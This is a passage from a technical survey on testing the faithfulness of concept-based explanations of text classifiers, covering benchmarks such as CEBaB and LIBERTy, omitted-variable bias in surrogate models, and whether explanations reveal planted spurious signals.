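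The remaining four did worse. Three (TCAV, ConceptSHAP and CausaLM) rely on the classifier's internals or its training procedure. The fourth, CONEXP, subtracts the classifier's average output on reviews with one value of an aspect from its average on reviews with another. This is much like the rate difference in the one-concept-at-a-time analysis and implies the same effect for every review.

The winning baseline predicts the effect of a change, but it is of limited use as an explanation because it has no weights that a reader could inspect.

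### The S-Learner

The S-Learner is the closest relative of a concept-count surrogate in these tests. It works in three steps:

1. A separate model reads the review and predicts the value of each aspect.
2. A logistic regression learns to predict the classifier's output from the four values.
3. To estimate an effect, the method changes one value, leaves the other three alone and subtracts the regression's old output from its new one.

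The same procedure works with counts. For a review with one sentence of praise and three complaints about the service, the earlier logistic surrogate predicted a 31% probability of a positive label. It predicts 73% without the complaints, so it implies an effect of 42 percentage points. Suppose an editor removes the complaints and the classifier's own probability rises from 35% to 60%. The real effect is 25 points, so the surrogate overstated it by 17 points.

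CEBaB cannot test the counting, because it gives each aspect one value per review, however many sentences mention it. A test would need versions of the same review with three, two, one and no complaints, so that the classifier's outputs could be compared with the surrogate's predictions of 31%, 45%, 60% and 73%.

The S-Learner's good result also comes from favourable conditions, since its list included every aspect that the workers edited.

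### Texts generated from known causes

Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026), in *LIBERTy*, object that CEBaB's reviews are short, that four concepts are few, and that a person's edit only approximates what the reviewer would have written. They avoid human editing by generating the texts from a set of equations. The procedure has four steps:

1. The equations give each concept a value that depends on other concepts and on random noise. In the dataset of job applications, for example, gender affects education and work experience, which in turn affect the applicant's quality.
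2. GPT-4o writes a text from these values. It also receives a persona, such as a few facts about the applicant, and a template based on the structure of real texts.
3. To make a changed version, the program sets one concept to a new value, keeps the noise and recalculates every concept that depends on the changed one.
4. GPT-4o writes the text again with the same persona and template. Its settings remove randomness from the choice of words, so differences between the two texts come from the concepts.

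The third step affects what the test measures, because if changing an applicant's gender also changes their education, the concept effect of gender includes the effect of education. A surrogate's weight for gender measures the effect with education held fixed, so an analyst testing a surrogate on these texts would have to update the education count as well.

The three datasets contain interviews with nurses, medical forum posts, and personal statements by job applicants. Classifiers predict workplace violence from the interviews and a disease from the forum posts. Each dataset has at least eight concepts and about 900 to 1,300 pairs of texts, with an average length of over 300 words. Toker and colleagues explained five classifiers. They trained DeBERTa, T5 and a small Qwen model on the tasks, and used Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-4o with only a prompt.

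The evaluation includes order-faithfulness as well as the average of the three distances. Order-faithfulness measures how often the explanation correctly predicts which of two possible changes to the same text raises the classifier's score for each label more. Guessing would give about 0.5.

| Method | How it estimates the effect of a change | Error (lower is better) | Order-faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
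| FT Match | Finds a similar text with the new value, using a model trained on the same task | 0.34 | 0.74 |
| ConVecs | Finds a text with similar predicted probabilities for all concepts | 0.44 | 0.69 |
| Approx | Finds a text with the same predicted concept values (the CEBaB baseline) | 0.45 | 0.69 |
| ST Match | Finds a similar text, using a general-purpose sentence model | 0.49 | 0.65 |
| PT Match | Finds a similar text, using a model without training on the task | 0.51 | 0.64 |
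| CF Gen | Has a language model rewrite the text | 0.55 | 0.49 |
| LEACE (disease dataset only) | Removes the concept from the classifier's internal representation | 0.65 | 0.46 |

An eighth method, ConceptSHAP, gives only global explanations. The tests did not include the S-Learner or any other surrogate that uses concept values. The most similar methods tested were ConVecs and Approx, which compare texts only by their concepts, and both did fairly well.

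The poor result for rewriting is surprising, because rewriting had beaten the matching methods on CEBaB. Toker and colleagues suggest that people and language models edit a short review in much the same way, by changing as few words as possible. If so, a method's score on a benchmark built from human edits would partly reflect how well it imitates human editors. The LIBERTy texts have their own bias, since GPT-4o wrote all of them and was also one of the classifiers.

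Global explanations often rank concepts, so Toker and colleagues also compared each method's top three with the three concepts that had the largest effects. Across the three pairs of dataset and classifier shown, every method missed at least one of these concepts at least once. FT Match found all three for DeBERTa on the disease posts (sensitivity to light, facial pain and dizziness). For GPT-4o on the job applications, the true top three were work experience, education and race, but FT Match listed age instead of race, which would have led an auditor checking for discrimination to the wrong conclusion.

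Using the same pairs, Toker and colleagues also report that the two prompted models react less to race, gender and age than the trained ones do. They suspect that the prompted models' developers trained them to react less. There is at least one exception, on the nurse interviews, where GPT-4o reacted more strongly to race than any other classifier did (0.72, against 0.48 in the equations that generated the data).

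### Fitting the explanation to rewritten texts

Changed texts can also help build an explanation, because they can separate concepts that nearly always occur together in real reviews. *Beyond Attribution* (Liu, Yu and Zhang, 2026) describes UnCLE, a method that does this with a language model. UnCLE adapts four existing methods that normally mask or replace single words: LIME; Anchors; Kernel SHAP, which, like LIME, gives each word a weight; and LORE, which learns rules from a decision tree.

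To explain the prediction for one sentence, the adapted version of LIME proceeds as follows:

1. A language model lists the sentence's concepts, in the same way as for a Text Bottleneck Model.
2. The method picks a random combination of them to keep and to remove.
3. DeepSeek-V3, a large language model, writes a similar sentence that has the first group of concepts and lacks the second.
4. The classifier labels the new sentence.
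5. After many repetitions, LIME fits a linear surrogate to the labels, using the presence of each concept.

Because the combinations are random, the concepts are roughly uncorrelated in the new sentences, as long as the rewriting follows instructions. To check whether it does, Liu and colleagues had DeepSeek-V3 write ten versions of 250 sentences from each of four datasets, and they ran a similar test with an image model. On average, 96.8% of the results followed the instructions. For text, the figure ranged from 94.7% on fake news to 98.1% on a dataset of named people and places.

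Liu and colleagues report that concepts raised the fidelity of the four methods by 56.8% on average. That average combines different measures, and the individual results are easier to interpret. For BERT on film reviews, Anchors' word-based rules applied to only 3.9% of the altered texts, while its concept-based rules applied to 24.5%. Liu and colleagues also combined the different forms of explanation and used them to predict whether BERT would keep its original answer on a rewritten review. These predictions were correct for 92.6% of the reviews, compared with 82.4% for a Text Bottleneck Model. UnCLE learns from the same kind of rewritten text used in this test, which gives it an advantage.

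The main risk is that a rewrite changes more than the analyst requested. The 96.8% figure covers only the requested concepts. DeepSeek-V3 is prompted to write a "similar" sentence of 5 to 20 words, but not to keep everything else the same. A version without the complaint about the waiter might also be shorter, calmer or less specific. If the calmer tone changes the classifier's output, the surrogate will attribute that change to the service.

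Four concepts have only 16 combinations, so a thousand rewrites give about 60 examples of each, enough for accidental differences in wording to average out. But more rewrites don't correct the error that arises when removing a complaint nearly always makes the tone calmer too. One precaution is to ask for rewrites that change no concept and measure how much the classifier's output changes. An annotator can also recount all the listed concepts after each rewrite, and the analyst can discard versions in which the wrong ones changed.

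### Deleting a concept

Deletion avoids the rewriter's side effects. For a method that counts sentences, the analyst can remove every sentence that contains the concept. An analyst with access to a model's internals can delete the concept there instead. The model represents a text as a list of numbers h, and a concept may correspond to a direction v in the space of such lists. Li, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Readability and Faithfulness of Concept-based Explanations*, give the smallest change that removes it:

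h′ = h − ((v · h) / (v · v)) v

For example, if h is (3, 4) and v is (1, 0), then h′ is (0, 4). The model continues from h′, and the change in its output measures how much the model relied on the concept. Alternatively, the analyst can add a very small amount of the concept and see how quickly the output changes.

Li and colleagues applied several versions of this test to 200 concepts from a small language model. The versions agreed only moderately, with an average correlation of about 0.5, so the choice of test can change which concepts look important. One version, which measured how a small addition changed the model's training loss, was unreliable because its results varied too much from one set of texts to another.

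Kumar, Dalal and Ahuja (2025), in *Towards Spatially-Aware and Optimally Faithful Concept-Based Explanations*, raise two objections to deletion, based on image classifiers. It is unclear how to delete one concept without disturbing others. The altered input may also be unlike anything the classifier has seen, in which case the classifier's output may mean little. Both objections apply to text. Deleting "The waiter brought the superb tiramisu an hour late" to remove the complaint about service also removes the praise for the food, and a review that loses most of its sentences may no longer read like a review.

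Kumar and colleagues prefer to measure how closely a surrogate matches the classifier's scores for all labels. This is again a measure of fidelity, so it has the weakness described at the start of this section. However, they define a completely faithful explanation as one whose surrogate matches the classifier on every possible input, which would include the edited texts.

### The same concept in harmful and harmless texts

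Another test keeps the concept the same and varies the context. *Concept-Based Explanations to Test for False Causal Relationships* (Nejadgholi, Kiritchenko and colleagues, 2023) studies classifiers of abusive language. Abusive comments often contain words of disgust or anger, but so do people's accounts of being abused. A classifier that treats negative emotion as sufficient evidence of abuse will flag both.

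The test uses 280 short sentences from an existing collection. In half of them, the writer calls a protected group disgusting or something similar. In the other half, the writer objects to such language, as in "You have to stop calling [IDENTITY] disgusting." The concept is present in every sentence, so a classifier can separate the halves only by using the context.

For each classifier, they calculated the accuracy at every possible threshold for calling a text abusive, and took the area under this curve:

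False_Suff = 1 − area under the accuracy curve

A classifier that gives both halves the same range of probabilities is right half the time at any threshold, so it scores 0.5. The three classifiers, named after their training data, scored 0.40 (Jigsaw), 0.41 (Civil Comments) and 0.50 (TweetEval), so TweetEval did no better than a classifier that ignores the context.

The other two scores are harder to interpret. Suppose a classifier gives every harmless sentence a 0.90 probability of being hateful and every hateful sentence 0.99. A threshold of 0.95 separates them perfectly, but the classifier scores only 0.455 because most other thresholds do not. Nejadgholi and colleagues count this as a fault, since finding the right threshold requires labelled data.

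A second set used groups such as doctors and teachers, with 40 abusive and 40 harmless sentences for each of four emotions. In one harmless sentence, a group "were infuriated by the injustice". TweetEval scored 0.35 or 0.36 for every emotion, whereas Jigsaw's scores ranged from 0.08 for disgust to 0.28 for anger.

This kind of test suits concept counts well. A surrogate that counts only sentences with negative emotion gives the same output for the hateful and the harmless sentence. On the first set, this describes TweetEval well but Jigsaw less well, even if both surrogates have equally large weights. Nejadgholi and colleagues compared the results with scores based on the classifiers' internals rather than with counts, and those scores also singled out TweetEval. The researchers warn that a classifier that passes may still have other flaws.

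### Asking someone to predict the output

A faithful explanation may still not help its reader. Simulatability measures whether it does, by asking a person or a language model to predict the classifier's output on new texts.

Liu and colleagues tried this with 18 graduate students and an image classifier. The students saw an image, the classifier's label and an explanation, then judged whether the label would stay the same for five altered versions. When they predicted no change, they were right 72.0% of the time with UnCLE's version of Anchors and 63.9% with an older method that gives each concept a weight. Before the study, the researchers showed the students a counter-intuitive explanation and kept only those who followed it. The results therefore describe people who trust the explanation over their own judgement, which not everyone would do.

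To predict the classifier's output from concept counts, the reader would learn the weights, count the concepts in a new review and add up the weighted counts. The reader's accuracy depends on the surrogate's fidelity, on whether the reader counts concepts the way the annotator did, and on the reader's arithmetic. A surrogate that relies on dessert instead of praise would also pass this test on ordinary reviews, but altered inputs like the ones the students saw can reveal the mistake.

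### ConSim

Studies with people are too slow and expensive for comparing many methods. Poché, Jacovi and colleagues (2025), in *ConSim*, therefore used language models to make the predictions. The test has three phases:

1. The language model receives a description of the task and, in some versions, a global explanation listing the important concepts for each class.
2. It sees 20 texts with the classifier's predictions, sometimes with an explanation for each one. Some versions skip this phase.
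3. It predicts the classifier's output for 20 new texts. It gets no explanations for these, because they would give away the answer.

The classifier had mislabelled half of the 40 texts. Otherwise the language model could have scored well by simply giving the correct labels.

The concepts in this study are directions in the classifier's internal representation, and most explanations described each one by the five words that activate it most. These concepts are not counts, but the same test could be used on any explanation that consists of named concepts and weights. Poché and colleagues compared five ways of finding the directions, on four datasets and five classifiers. Non-negative matrix factorisation, which builds each representation only by adding parts, ranked first. It beat having no explanation in 65% of the comparisons, by 7.6 percentage points of accuracy on average. Two common techniques,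 principal component analysis and singular value decomposition, ranked below having no explanation.

Explanations helped only when Poché and colleagues hid the names of the classes. When the language model GPT-4o-mini knew that the classes were "nurse", "physician" and "surgeon", it did about equally well with and without an explanation, apparently because it solved the task itself. With names like "Class_0" and no example predictions, it could only guess without an explanation, and explanations raised its accuracy by 15 points. When it also saw 20 example predictions, the gain was about 6 points. Adding explanations of individual predictions to the global explanation did not improve accuracy further.

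A simulator's high score is therefore weak evidence for an explanation unless it is compared with the simulator's score without the explanation. The problem could be worse for sentiment, where the simulator can judge each review from its text and ignore the counts.

### Language models as judges

A language model can test far more explanations than people can. ConSim covered more than 20,000 combinations of settings with GPT-4o-mini for about $7. With two Gemini models, the same method came first and the others ranked in nearly the same order. Language models are therefore useful for discarding weak methods before a study with people, but Poché and colleagues acknowledge they have no proof that people would produce the same ranking.

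A language model can read a list of 100 concepts at once, while the participants in the study by Ramaswamy and colleagues mostly preferred 32 or fewer. A language model's score is therefore weak evidence that an explanation is short enough for people.

Li and colleagues found that what the judge has to assess also matters. They tested a score in which a language model describes a concept from a few examples and then uses the description to guess where else the concept occurs. Three people rated how understandable the same concepts were, based both on the words that activate them and on the words they make the model produce. The score had a correlation of 0.54 with the ratings based on activating words, but only 0.09 with those based on produced words. It also varied too much when they repeated the measurement. Measuring how similar in meaning a concept's activating words are takes much less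 computation, and this measure had a correlation of 0.56 with the ratings based on those words.

If one language model proposes the concepts, counts them and then predicts the classifier's output in place of a human reader, it will probably apply the concepts the same way each time. A person may count them differently and so make a different prediction.

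## How an uncounted concept distorts the explanation

When a classifier responds to an unlisted concept, the surrogate usually attributes some of that concept's influence to listed concepts that occur alongside it. Statisticians call this omitted-variable bias, which has an exact formula when the surrogate is linear.

### The formula

Suppose the classifier's score depends on a listed concept with count n and an uncounted concept with count u:

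f(x) = b + w n(x) + v u(x)

The analyst knows only n and fits a surrogate with a single weight. Least squares, the standard way to fit a linear surrogate, sets that weight to Cov(n, f) / Var(n), where the covariance Cov measures how far two quantities rise and fall together. Substituting the formula for f gives

fitted weight = w + v × Cov(n, u) / Var(n)

The fraction is the slope of the line that best predicts u from n, which is how much u rises on average with each additional mention of the listed concept. The bias is this slope times v, the effect of the uncounted concept.

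With several listed concepts, the first step is to predict u from all their counts:

u = d_0 + δ_1 n_1 + … + δ_K n_K + r

Here r is the part of u that the listed counts cannot predict. Substituting this into the classifier's score gives each listed concept the weight w_k + v δ_k. The baseline changes by v d_0, and v r remains as the surrogate's error. Ding (2024) calls this result Cochran's formula in *Linear Model and Extensions*. *Long Story Short* (2021) calls the regression without the missing variable "short" and the one with it "long", so the bias is the short coefficient minus the long one.

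A listed weight is therefore correct if the classifier ignores the uncounted concept (v = 0) or if the listed concept doesn't help predict the uncounted one (δ_k = 0). As with annotation errors, collecting more reviews doesn't reduce the bias.

### A delivery app

Suppose a classifier scores restaurant reviews as F − S − 2D, where F is the number of sentences that praise the food, S is the number that complain about the service, and D is 1 if the review mentions a delivery app and 0 otherwise. The classifier might have learned to penalise mentions of delivery apps because its training data contained many complaints about cold deliveries. The analyst counts F and S but never thinks of D.

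F and S are independent, and each is 0 or 2 with equal probability. Half of the reviews mention the app, and D is independent of F. In the table's first case, D is also independent of S. In the second, 90% of the reviews with complaints mention the app, compared with 10% of those without.

| | App unrelated to complaints | App usually appears with complaints |
|---|---|---|
| Weight of food praise (true value 1) | 1 | 1 |
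| Weight of service complaints (true value −1) | −1 | −1.8 |
| Variance of the classifier's score | 3 | 4.6 |
| Variance the surrogate leaves unexplained | 1 | 0.36 |
| Explained variance (R²) | 67% | 92% |

In the second case, going from no complaints to two raises the chance that the app is mentioned by 0.8, or 0.4 per complaint. The fitted weight is therefore −1 + (−2 × 0.4) = −1.8. The unexplained variance falls because complaints now predict mentions of the app fairly well, so the surrogate can use complaints in place of those mentions.

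The surrogate with the correct weights has the lower fidelity, so an analyst who chose between the two by fidelity would trust the wrong explanation. Testing on new reviews from the same source wouldn't reveal the mistake, because those reviews would have the same correlation.

The error matters when someone uses the explanation to predict what a change would do. For a review with two complaints, a mention of the app and no praise, the second surrogate's score of −3.8 is close to the classifier's −4.

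| Edit to the review | Change in the classifier's score | Change the surrogate predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Remove both complaints, keep the app | +2 | +3.6 |
| Remove the app, keep both complaints | +2 | 0 |
| Remove the complaints and the app | +4 | +3.6 |

Ordinary reviews mostly differ in the third way, which is why the surrogate fits them well. But a restaurant that improved its service and kept its delivery business would gain much less than the surrogate predicts. An auditor relying on the surrogate would also miss that the classifier gives lower scores to reviews from customers who ordered in.

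In a collection where the app and complaints are unrelated, the surrogate would explain only 45% of the variance, compared with 67% for a newly fitted surrogate.

Omitted-variable bias can reverse the sign of a weight. If mentioning the app added 3 points instead of taking off 2, the weight of a complaint would be −1 + (3 × 0.4) = +0.2. A reader would conclude that complaining about the service makes a review slightly more positive.

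### Logistic surrogates

An uncounted concept can change the weights in a logistic surrogate even if it is independent of every concept on the list. Suppose a classifier's log odds of a positive label start at 2, fall by 2 if the review contains a complaint, and fall by 4 if it mentions the app. Complaints and mentions of the app each occur in half of the reviews, independently of each other.

Without a complaint, the classifier's average probability of a positive label is 50% (88% without the app and 12% with it). With a complaint, it is 26% (50% and 2%). A logistic surrogate that counts only complaints has to match these averages, so its weight for complaints is about −1.05 instead of −2.

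The weight of −1.05 correctly describes the change in the average probability, from 50% to 26%, but not the effect on any single review, where a complaint always lowers the log odds by 2. The surrogate would also underestimate the effect on reviews that don't mention the app, where a complaint lowers the probability by 38 percentage points.

### Adding more concepts

The obvious remedy is to count more concepts. Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael (2024), in *Isolated Causal Effects of Natural Language*, tested how much this helps when estimating a text's effect on its readers. They generated artificial counts of "helpful" votes for Amazon reviews, based on which of ten LIWC word categories each review contained, so they knew each category's true effect. They estimated these effects one at a time, controlling for between two and nine of the other categories. The more categories they included, the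 closer the estimates came to the true effects.

Adding a concept to the list can also make the other weights less accurate. Suppose the delivery-app classifier also adds 2 points if a review mentions a voucher, and vouchers, which restaurants send as an apology, occur with complaints exactly as often as the app does. Omitting the app then biases the weight of complaints by −0.8, and omitting vouchers biases it by +0.8, so a surrogate that omits both gives complaints the correct weight of −1. If the app and vouchers are otherwise unrelated, adding only the app removes the first bias but leaves the second, and the weight of complaints becomes −0.2.

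Lin and colleagues also give a limit on how large the bias can be:

|bias| ≤ σ ν C_Y C_D

The first factor, σ, is the typical error of a model that predicts the outcome from the listed concepts. The second, ν, comes from the weights the method gives to texts so that texts with and without the concept of interest are otherwise similar in content. ν is large when the other content nearly determines whether the concept is present. The analyst has to guess C_Y, which expresses how much the omitted concepts would improve the prediction of the outcome, and C_D, which expresses how much they would change the weights.

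In the second delivery-app case, the predicted change from removing both complaints is 3.6, and the real change is 2. Here σ is 0.6 and ν is 2. C_Y is 1 because the app accounts for everything the surrogate leaves unexplained, and C_D is 1.33. The limit is therefore 0.6 × 2 × 1 × 1.33 = 1.6, which equals the difference between the predicted and real changes. An analyst who had never thought of the app would not know C_D.

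Lin and colleagues divide an estimate's size by σν to summarise how well it withstands omissions, and call the result the robustness value. On the Amazon reviews, this value rose as the estimates improved. In the delivery-app example, it is 3.6 / (0.6 × 2) = 3 for the distorted estimate and 2 / (1 × 2) = 1 for the correct one. The value measures only how strong the omitted concepts would have to be to reverse an effect's sign. Both estimates have the right sign, but the distorted one has the higher value, so a high value is little evidence that an estimate's size is right.

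Leaving out concepts whose importance is known can make such numbers more meaningful. Lin and colleagues did this with Reddit posts by people taking one of two weight-loss drugs, where a clinical trial provided the true difference between the drugs. They removed word categories such as exercise and healing from their best representation of the posts and checked how far the lower limit of the estimate fell. It stayed above zero, but this limit ignores sampling error, and the ordinary 95% interval included zero for every representation they tried. An analyst with a concept list could run the same check, but it only covers omitted concepts about as strong as the ones removed.

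### A rare concept that decides the label

An uncounted concept can also go unnoticed because it is rare. Suppose a classifier gives a negative label to every review that mentions food poisoning, whatever else the review contains, and 1 review in 200 mentions it. A surrogate without this concept could agree with the classifier on 99.5% of reviews and still disagree with it on every review that mentions food poisoning.

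Comparing the surrogate with a constant guess does not reveal the problem. If the classifier calls 90% of reviews positive, the surrogate's skill is (0.995 − 0.9) / 0.1 = 0.95. A test on 200 random reviews has a 37% chance of including no mention of food poisoning.

Unlike the delivery app, a concept as rare as food poisoning hardly changes the other weights, so the explanation may describe ordinary reviews correctly. But on a site that processes a million reviews a year, the explanation would omit the deciding reason for 5,000 of them. Even if food poisoning is on the initial list, a penalty that keeps explanations short may well remove it, because including it improves agreement by only half a percentage point.

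### Hiding concepts from the surrogate

Researchers can use CEBaB, the collection of restaurant reviews edited by people, to measure how much a missing concept distorts an explanation. They can hide one or two of its four aspects from a surrogate, then compare the effects the surrogate implies for the remaining aspects with the effects of real edits.

The 2024 paper introducing the Missingness-aware Causal Concept Explainer (MCCE) reports this test. MCCE fits a linear surrogate to the listed concepts and to additional "pseudo-concepts", unnamed variables meant to capture the influence of whatever is missing. It constructs these variables to be uncorrelated with the listed concepts. The table shows the average Euclidean distance between the implied and real effects for BERT.

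| Method | One aspect hidden | Two aspects hidden |
|---|---|---|
| S-Learner (a surrogate on the visible aspects) | 1.10 | 1.29 |
| MCCE | 0.99 | 1.02 |
| Causal Proxy Model | 0.98 | 1.01 |

MCCE almost matches the Causal Proxy Model, which needs far more expensive data. *Causal Proxy Models for Concept-Based Model Explanations* (Wu, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues, 2022) builds this model by training a second neural network that starts as a copy of the classifier. The new network learns to match the classifier's output on ordinary reviews. When a review comes with a marker for a change, such as making the service positive, the network learns to predict the classifier's output for a version of the review with that change.

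In their own tests, with all four aspects available, the error for BERT was 0.45 when people had written the changed versions and 0.63 when each changed version was another review with the right values for the four aspects. Uncounted concepts may explain part of this difference, because a person editing a review leaves much of its other content alone, while two separate reviews can differ in anything that nobody labelled.

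Wu and colleagues also gave the edited reviews to the S-Learner as extra training data, but its error fell only from 0.74 to 0.73. The S-Learner doesn't use the pairing between each original review and its edited version.

The errors in the MCCE comparison seem to be on a different scale from those reported by Abraham and colleagues. The baseline that looks for another review with the right aspect values has an error of 1.52 in the MCCE tests and 0.81 in theirs. They also tested a random explanation, the difference between two random sets of probabilities, which had an error of 0.94. If the scales were the same, every method in the table above would be worse than random.

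### Whether pseudo-concepts correct the weights

MCCE adds pseudo-concepts to the surrogate to account for the missing concepts. Under ordinary least squares, these don't stop the surrogate from attributing the missing concepts' influence to the listed ones, because the pseudo-concepts are orthogonal to the listed concepts.

By the Frisch–Waugh–Lovell theorem, as stated in *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023), a variable's weight in a regression with many variables is the slope of the outcome on the part of that variable that the others can't predict. Orthogonal pseudo-concepts predict nothing about the listed counts, so adding them to the regression leaves the listed weights unchanged.

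In the second delivery-app case, the best possible pseudo-concept is r = D − 0.1 − 0.4S, the part of D that the complaints cannot predict. Adding it gives the surrogate

g = −0.2 + F − 1.8S − 2r

which reproduces the classifier's score for every review. Its fidelity is perfect, but the weight of complaints is still −1.8, and the surrogate still predicts that removing both complaints raises the score by 3.6. The mistake is to hold r constant. If S falls from 2 to 0 and the review still mentions the app, r rises by 0.8, which takes 1.6 points off the score and leaves the correct change of 2.

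The theorem applies exactly only to least squares. In a logistic or penalized surrogate, pseudo-concepts could change the weights of the listed concepts somewhat, but they still would not contain the part of the missing concept that overlaps with the listed ones. In a linear surrogate, that part causes the bias.

So why does MCCE do better than the S-Learner? The answer may lie in how the tests calculate an effect. The original S-Learner subtracts one surrogate output from another, so an error that affects both equally cancels. The version in the MCCE tests instead subtracts the classifier's actual output for the original review. The implied effect is then

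g(x′) − f(x) = [g(x′) − g(x)] + [g(x) − f(x)]

The second bracket is the surrogate's error on the original review, which does not depend on the change. Pseudo-concepts reduce this error, so they can improve the result without improving any listed weight.

In the first delivery-app case, the surrogate −1 + F − S has the correct weights. Removing the complaints from a review with two complaints and no praise raises the classifier's score by 2, whether or not the review mentions the app. The surrogate gives the changed review −1, while the classifier gives the original −4 with the app and −2 without it. Subtracting the classifier's score from the surrogate's gives an effect of 3 or 1, so the error is 1 either way. A pseudo-concept that captures the app reduces the error to 0, although the weight of complaints was already correct at −1. Subtracting the surrogate's score for the original review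 from its score for the changed one would also have reduced the error to 0, with no pseudo-concept.

This could explain MCCE's whole advantage in the table, and perhaps why the S-Learner gets worse when a second aspect is hidden, since a surrogate with fewer aspects fits the original reviews less closely. Running the original S-Learner with the same aspects hidden would show how much of the gain remains. Until someone runs that comparison, the results are weak evidence that MCCE corrects omitted-variable bias.

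### Models with a residual pathway

Concept bottleneck models, which are built to predict from concepts, have the same problem. *Disentangled Concept-Residual Models* describes how earlier work handled incomplete concept lists by adding a connection that bypasses the concepts and carries the missing information. This makes the model more accurate, but the information in the added connection has no human-readable labels.

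An uncounted concept can also interfere when someone corrects another concept by hand. Marcou, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues point out in *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) that such a correction often leaves the residual variables unchanged. *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) examines how correcting only some concepts can do harm when information about concepts leaks into a concept-based model's representations.

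Marcou and colleagues solve this by modelling the concepts and the residual variables together, so that correcting one concept also updates the residual variables correlated with it. This makes sense when the model has misread a text. If a person points out that a review contains no complaints, the review is also less likely to mention the app. But measuring a concept's effect requires removing the complaints while leaving any mention of the app unchanged, and updating that mention would bring back the predicted change of 3.6.

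### Two-stage regression

*Debiasing Concept-Based Explanations with Causal Analysis* (Bahadori and Heckerman, 2020) addresses a related problem in images. An annotator who sees a dark bird in green light may record its back as green. The lighting then affects both the picture and the recorded concept, and a model can learn a connection between them that is unrelated to the species.

The solution comes from economics, where researchers often want to know how x affects y when something unobserved affects both. They look for an instrument, a variable that is related to x, is independent of the unobserved influence, and affects y only through x. In the first stage, they predict x from the instrument. In the second, they predict y from the predicted x, which no longer contains the unobserved influence.

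Bahadori and Heckerman use the correct label as the instrument. They assume that the label determines the true concepts, apart from random noise, and that the context adds its own contribution to what annotators record. They also assume that this context is independent of the label. Averaging the recorded values within each class then removes the influence of the context, except for a constant. The method has four steps:

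1. Calculate the average recorded value of each concept for each label.
2. Train a network to predict these averages from the image.
3. Train a second model to predict the label from the predicted concept values.
4. Subtract each concept's overall average to get the explanation for an image.

They tested this on 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, annotated with 312 concepts. The correct species was among the model's top five guesses for 49.3% of the test images, up from 39.5% without the correction. One Pelagic cormorant had the highest possible score for a green back, apparently because of reflections. The average score for its species was 0.12, and the corrected model predicted 0.11.

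They also removed the concepts that each method ranked as least important and retrained the last step. The corrected model kept a larger share of its original accuracy. On artificial data, the correction brought the estimated concepts closer to the true ones, but they matched perfectly only when the influence of the context was orthogonal to that of the label.

For 112 of the 312 concepts, the image was a better guide to the annotation than the species was. Bahadori and Heckerman attribute this to noise or hidden context, but the evidence for that is unclear. Birds of the same species also differ, for example between males and females, and the image shows these differences while the species name does not. Replacing an annotation with the species average could therefore erase a correct observation.

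The method doesn't require a complete list of concepts, but it doesn't correct for an uncounted concept like the delivery app. Its main assumption is that the hidden influence is independent of the label, but the app changes the classifier's output. For example, without praise for the food, the score is −S − 2D. If this score is the label, its possible values are −4, −2 and 0, and the average number of complaints at these values is 2, 1 and 0, respectively. A surrogate based on these averages fits perfectly with a weight of −2 per complaint, twice the true value. This happens even if the app is unrelated to complaints, in which case ordinary regression gives the correct weight of −1.

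When a classifier has only two labels, as many sentiment classifiers do, each concept has just two averages, one for positive reviews and one for negative. Praise for the food and complaints about the service then become perfectly correlated, and neither adds information beyond the label.

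## How reliance on an unlisted concept can be found

A reader can check the concepts that an explanation mentions, but may never notice that it omits one the classifier relies on. *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) tested how serious this problem is by training image classifiers to rely on planted signals.

### Planted signals

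The images were X-rays of hands, X-rays of knees and photographs of dogs. For the hand X-rays, which are classified by the person's stage of development, the researchers pasted a hospital tag onto every training image from before puberty. Other classifiers learned from images with a striped pattern or a blurred background. To confirm that a classifier used its signal (the tag, stripes or blur), they added the signal to images that the classifier had put in other classes, and measured how many moved to the class that had the signal in training. They counted a classifier as relying on the signal if more than 85% moved, and as normal if fewer than 10% moved whichever signal they added.

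One of the explanation methods, TCAV, measures how sensitive a classifier is to concepts that the user supplies. It revealed the tag and the stripes when they were among these concepts, but detected the blur poorly even then. When the signal was not among them, a statistical test found no difference between the normal and the defective classifier in the scores of the remaining concepts. A difference may still have existed, but a person reading the scores would have had little evidence of the defect. Heat-maps also raised false alarms by highlighting the tag for classifiers that did not use it.

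Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Some had been told about possible planted signals. The table gives the median answers.

| Explanation shown | Not told: normal classifier | Not told: defective classifier | Told: normal classifier | Told: defective classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heat-map | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
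| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

Only people who knew about the signals and saw TCAV's explanations rejected the defective classifier. People who had not been told about the signals still rated it a point lower when they saw a heat-map or TCAV's explanations. But that lower rating was a 3, the middle of the scale, and few companies would withdraw a product because of it.

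Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, replied that explanations can contain evidence of an unknown signal even if people don't see it. They replaced the person with a second neural network. For each signal, they trained 200 classifiers on simple pictures of shapes, 100 that relied on the signal and 100 that did not. They trained the second network on explanations of 70 classifiers of each kind, then had it predict which kind of classifier each explanation of the remaining 60 came from. Guessing would score 0.5.

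| Explanation | First set of images | Second set of images |
|---|---|---|
| Heat-map | 0.72–0.83 | 0.99–1.00 |
| Influential training images | 0.80–0.89 | 0.68–0.87 |
| Concepts | 0.71–0.74 | 0.57–0.72 |

The results are compatible with those of Adebayo and colleagues. The network was trained on explanations of 70 classifiers with the signal it had to detect, whereas an auditor usually has one classifier and no labelled examples. Concepts were the weakest evidence in five of the six comparisons, and they worked mainly on images that contained the signal. On images from unrelated classes that lacked the signal, they scored only 0.56 to 0.65.

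Neither experiment used text. Adebayo and colleagues cite a similar study of text classifiers by Bastings and colleagues (2021). That study tested methods that score individual words and found that their success depended on the task, the signal and the dataset.

### Completeness

If people can't be relied on to notice a missing concept, a number might warn them. Yeh, Kim and colleagues, in *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks* (2020), propose a completeness score:

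η = (A_concepts − A_random) / (A_classifier − A_random)

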